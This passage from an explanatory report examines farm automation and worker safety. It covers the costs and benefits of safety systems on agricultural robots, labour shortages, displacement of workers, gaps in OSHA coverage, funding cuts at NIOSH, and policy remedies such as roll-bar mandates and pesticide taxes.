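| Farm's gain if it bears all injury costs | $17,345 | $380 |

The pruning machine is so profitable that injury costs barely affect the decision to buy it. Even if the true injury rate were four times the official one, avoided injuries would be worth less than 6% of the wages saved. The safety system's total benefits exceed its price, but buying it would make financial sense for the farm only if the farm bore at least 72% of injury costs.

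Counting deaths widens the gap between the safety system's total benefit and the farm's share of it. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. On that scale, at the sector's 2024 death rate, the yearly risk of death for four workers amounts to about $8,400. Halving that risk would add about $4,200 a year to the system's benefit, but very little of that would appear in the farm's accounts.

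The assumption that sensors halve all injuries is generous, because they wouldn't stop falls or back strain. Nobody has measured how many injuries such systems prevent, so a buyer has no reliable figure. Wages, by comparison, are easy to calculate. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* describes the usual purchase as a large initial cost that a farm recovers through lower labour costs and less dependence on seasonal workers.

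### How labour shortages shape the machines

The number of H-2A visas, which let foreign workers do seasonal farm work in the United States, grew eightfold between 2005 and 2024, according to *As labor costs rise, AI is learning to farm* (Atkins, 2025). In Illinois, employers had to pay these workers at least $19.57 an hour in 2025, when the state minimum wage was $15. They also had to provide housing and transport and pay more than $300 per worker in fees. Parker Flamm, who grows peaches and apples in the state, told Atkins that half of every dollar his orchard makes goes on labour.

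Engineers therefore concentrate on the tasks that take the most hours. Californian growers hire about 850 million hours of labour a year, two thirds of them for harvesting, according to Western Grower & Shipper (2025). *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor* (2025) found that small improvements in the share of fruit picked, picking speed or bruising would greatly improve a robot's profitability. A company acting on those results would invest next in the gripper or the camera.

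Some of this technology will protect workers anyway, since harvesting involves ladders, heavy loads and hours of stooping. Saunders has mechanised potting, so his workers bend less. Mark Rodgers, a dairy farmer in Georgia, said milking robots let his workers move to less physically demanding jobs.

But some of the most dangerous tasks take little time. Mixing and loading pesticide took the French apple growers only about 15 minutes a day but exposed them to about as much of it as spraying did. At $25 an hour, a machine that did this job would save $6.25 a day in labor. Farmers also rarely have to break up crusted grain in a bin, but doing so can kill them within minutes.

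Wage policy can also change the incentive to automate. In October 2025 the US Department of Labor changed how it sets guest workers' minimum pay, which lowered that pay in most states. Cheaper labour makes labour-saving machines less attractive, including those that would have kept workers out of danger.

### Does automation displace farm workers?

Researchers at the University of California, Davis found that automation changes how people work on farms without displacing them, and that the machines still depend on human knowledge. The university publicised the research in *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong* (Quinton, October 2026).

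Earlier machines displaced people. Apicella reports in *Automation in Agriculture*, a review of 33 studies, that mechanising the sugarcane harvest in Brazil reduced the demand for labour by 64% and hit low-skilled workers hardest. In Zambia, tractors doubled farmers' incomes but reduced the need for traditional farm labour. According to Nicholson's figures, California's tomato harvester eliminated tens of thousands of jobs.

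The findings are compatible if the effect of automation depends on how much of the work a machine takes over. A cane harvester replaces the cutter completely, while people still have to pick the strawberries when a robot carries the trays. The Davis result is therefore a better guide to the effects of today's partial automation than to those of a robot that could pick fruit as quickly and cheaply as a person. Any study of farms that have already automated can also miss people who no longer work there.

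Farm jobs can also disappear without robots. The number of farm workers in California fell by 32% between 2003 and 2017, according to Delbridge (2021), before robotic harvesting was a practical option for most fresh fruit. Flamm's family has cut its zucchini from 400 acres to 50 because it can't afford the workers. Hans Bishop, another Illinois farmer, gave up vegetables in 2023, partly because of labour costs, and now grows only corn and soybeans. Antonio De Loera-Brust of the United Farm Workers told Agri-Pulse that his members were less likely to lose their jobs to robots than to guest workers, other crops or imported food.

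If the Davis researchers are right, most workers will stay in the fields, doing different tasks beside the machines. Farms therefore can't rely on removing workers to make the work safer, and safety will depend on how engineers and managers arrange those tasks.

### Farms that safety law barely reaches

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can't use its budget to enforce safety rules on a farm with ten or fewer employees, not counting the farmer's family, unless the farm has had a temporary labour camp in the past year. OSHA can't fine such a farm even if a worker dies there. Congress has renewed this restriction every year since the 1970s. Some states, including California, run their own safety agencies and can inspect small farms with state money.

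Leigh and colleagues estimated that small farms accounted for about a quarter of employees' injuries and illnesses, before adjusting for missing or unreported cases. OSHA's rules don't cover self-employed people, including farmers.

The exemption of most small farms from OSHA enforcement probably has more effect on old tractors than on new robots. Adoption of farm technology rises sharply with income, as Atkins reports, so most robots go to large farms that OSHA can inspect. The weakness on those farms is that OSHA has no specific standard for driverless tractors, only a general requirement to protect workers from serious known hazards. OSHA has had a roll-bar rule for tractors since 1976, but it applies only to those built after the rule took effect and driven by employees, and OSHA can't enforce it on most small farms.

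There may also be fewer inspectors. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved about $210 million for OSHA's federal enforcement in 2027, nearly $33 million less than in 2026, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*.

Britain has no such exemption. Its main safety law, passed in 1974, covers employers of every size and requires self-employed farmers to protect other people from the risks of their work. Yet relative to the average for all industries, farming's death rate is even higher in Britain than in the United States, although the absolute rate appears lower. Wide legal coverage gives inspectors the power to act, but they still have to visit farms to use it.

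### Workers' influence and the obstacles to research

Hired workers seldom choose or design the machines they use. De Loera-Brust said the union supports technology that makes jobs safer and more dignified, but he questioned whether innovation would be driven by workers' wellbeing "or just the profit motive as always". Guest workers have particular reason not to complain, because their visas tie them to an employer who must apply again to bring them back the next year. Federal law also gives no farm worker a protected right to unionise.

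Workers can identify problems that a grower's accounts don't show. Juventino Garcia Chavez, who comes from Oaxaca in Mexico each year to work in Flamm's orchard, told Atkins that he likes picking cucumbers least because he has to bend for hours in the summer sun. An engineer who looked only at labour costs might automate a different crop first.

Safety researchers have trouble getting access too. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* lists four obstacles that participants in the SAFER AG workshop identified: logistics, intellectual property, long timelines and lack of funding. A harvest crew may stay on a farm for only a few weeks, so researchers have little time to watch the same people work. A manufacturer may refuse to share sensor records because they could show competitors where its machine fails. A software update can also change how a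 machine behaves before a three-year study ends.

Working with developers earlier would help with some of these problems. Lincoln and Elliott cite a 2021 review that found only 19% of new farm robots were on the market, so there was still time to influence the design of the rest. They encourage researchers to join the committees that write machinery standards, although that process is slow.

### Cuts to farm-safety research in 2025 and 2026

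NIOSH funds 12 regional centres for farm safety, according to Agri-Pulse's *Trump administration restores staff at workplace safety agency*. The US health department began mass layoffs at NIOSH in April 2025, and the centres' directors told KBIA that their funding would end that autumn. Jeff Bender, who directs the centre in Minnesota, had sampled only half the farms in a study of how livestock affect farmers' gut bacteria and had no money for the genetic analysis. The centres apply for five years of funding but receive it one year at a time, so a cut can stop a study halfway.

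According to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*, the layoffs affected about 90% of the institute's staff. Many spent the second half of 2025 on paid leave while lawsuits continued. The department revoked all the layoff notices on 12 January 2026, as LHSFNA's *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency's Future* reports.

Congress then rejected the proposed cut and gave NIOSH $366.8 million for 2026, compared with $362.8 million in 2025 and the $73 million President Trump had requested, according to the professional association AIHA (2026). The increase was only 1%, probably less than inflation. The total included the $30 million for the farm centres. By September 2026 the institute was making five-year awards again, including $8.5 million for a centre that trains safety specialists, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Awards $8.5 Million for Occupational Safety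 and Health Training* (2026).

For 2027 the White House asked for $92.2 million and would end the research programme that has usually included the farm centres. The House committee would keep the programme. It approved $311.2 million, 15% less than in 2026, Safety+Health reports.

The funding was restored, but the interruption still did damage. Rautiainen, who also directs the Nebraska centre, had suggested to some of his staff that they start looking for other jobs. Researchers also can't go back and study a harvest season they missed, even after a grant is restored.

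### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Subsidies help most when a device works but the buyer gains too little from it. Roll bars are the best example. Owners in the US rebate programme report one avoided death or permanent disability per 130 tractors, so if each rebate cost $1,000, avoiding one would cost $130,000. That would still be good value if the owners had overstated the benefit several times over. In the purchase example, a grant of $2,700 towards the $5,000 safety system would make up the farm's loss, whereas a grant for the pruning machine would pay for something the grower would buy anyway.

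American proposals have paid more attention to automation itself. A 2023 bill in Congress would have provided $20 million a year for research on mechanising fruit and vegetable crops, with priority for projects that retrain affected workers. Igino Cafiero, who founded the driverless tractor company Bear Flag Robotics, instead suggested giving growers money to buy machines, such as laser weeders if the aim is to use less herbicide. Such grants would reward a public benefit only if they went to farms that cut their herbicide use.

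Governments can attach safety conditions to money they already spend. Since 2025 all EU countries have had to reduce subsidies to farms that break certain labour and safety laws, including rules on work equipment. It is too early to know whether this prevents injuries. A similar condition on research grants could require manufacturers to record and share near misses, which would reduce the secrecy that SAFER AG participants complained about. Neither condition affects companies or farms that take no public money.

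Finnish farmers must insure themselves against accidents at work, and in 1997 the insurer began charging less to farmers who made no claims. Rautiainen and his colleagues found that this discount reduced claims by about 10%, mainly those for less serious injuries. Some farmers may have stopped reporting minor injuries to keep the discount. A discount for installing a proven safety device would avoid that problem, because the insurer could check that the device was installed instead of counting claims.

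Pesticide rules can reward better equipment at little public cost. The EPA awards points for targeted spraying based on the area left unsprayed. Britain ties the reward more closely to pollution by letting farmers leave narrower unsprayed strips beside some watercourses if their sprayers have passed a drift test. Denmark goes further and has taxed pesticides since 2013 according to their estimated harm to health and the environment. Sales of the more harmful products fell afterwards, though the early fall was exaggerated because farmers had stocked up before the change.

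A charge on nitrogen would give farmers a reason to cut the last, most wasteful part of the fertiliser dose. The Netherlands charged farms for their surplus nitrogen and phosphorus from 1998 to 2005, and surpluses on dairy farms fell. This kind of charge rewards any method that reduces the surplus, whether a machine-learning model or better feed. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that the Dutch system broke EU law, which requires limits on how much fertiliser farmers apply, and the Netherlands replaced the charge with such limits.

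The evidence for designing with workers is mixed. In a randomised trial in Finnish kitchens, staff helped redesign their tasks, but their muscle and joint pain did not decrease. A simple change worked better in Californian vineyards. In the 1990s, University of California researchers gave grape pickers a smaller tub, which reduced the weight of a full load from 57 pounds to about 46. The pickers reported much less pain, with little loss of output. Consulting workers costs little while a machine is still a prototype, but it protects them only if the designer then removes some of the load or hazard.

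### Do profitable machines spread faster than required ones?

Manufacturers can reply that farms adopt profitable machines faster than equipment the law requires. The North American acreage worked by driverless tractors tripled in a year without any requirement to use them, while 41% of US farm tractors still had no roll bar in 2006, 30 years after OSHA's rule. Requirements also add costs. Regulation cost Californian fruit and vegetable growers $109 an acre in 2005 and $1,600 in 2024, according to Western Grower & Shipper, the magazine of a trade association that campaigns against such costs. These figures cover regulation in general, not only safety rules. The Social Science Research Council reports that large companies in California's Salinas Valley say labour costs and regulation are pushing them towards Peru, Chile and Mexico. If production moves, the injuries and pollution it causes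 will occur in those countries instead.

Farms can also be slow to adopt equipment that is supposed to save them money. Sensors and machines that adjust chemical use to field conditions have been available since the 1990s, yet only 27% of US farms and ranches used them, according to a 2023 government study that Atkins cites. Bishop bought his first satellite guidance system in 2025, and his three tractors are all second-hand.

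Law can also make a machine profitable. Brazilian cane cutters traditionally burned the fields before harvest, because burned cane is much easier to cut by hand. In 2002 the state of São Paulo passed a law to phase out burning, partly to reduce air pollution, and growers turned to mechanical harvesters. The law reduced smoke and exhausting hand labor, but many cutters lost their income.

Sweden is the clearest case of a requirement that saved lives. It made roll bars compulsory on new tractors in 1959 and later extended the rule to older ones. In a 1996 comparison of several countries, Bengt Springfeldt reported that Swedish deaths from overturns fell from 17 per 100,000 tractors in 1957 to 0.3 in 1990. Better tractors and safer driving may have contributed, but the 98% fall is close to what roll bars and enclosed cabs should achieve.

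Roll bars were a good candidate for a requirement because they were cheap and engineers knew they worked. Person-detecting sensors are not yet as well proven, and a strict rule could keep out machines that are safer than the ones they would replace, as may be happening with California's tractor rule. A $5,000 safety system also adds 17% to the cost of a $30,000 machine, compared with less than 6% for a $90,000 tractor. Requiring such systems only on new machines would spare farmers the cost of refitting old ones, but Sweden got its rollover deaths so low by also requiring roll bars on tractors farmers already owned.
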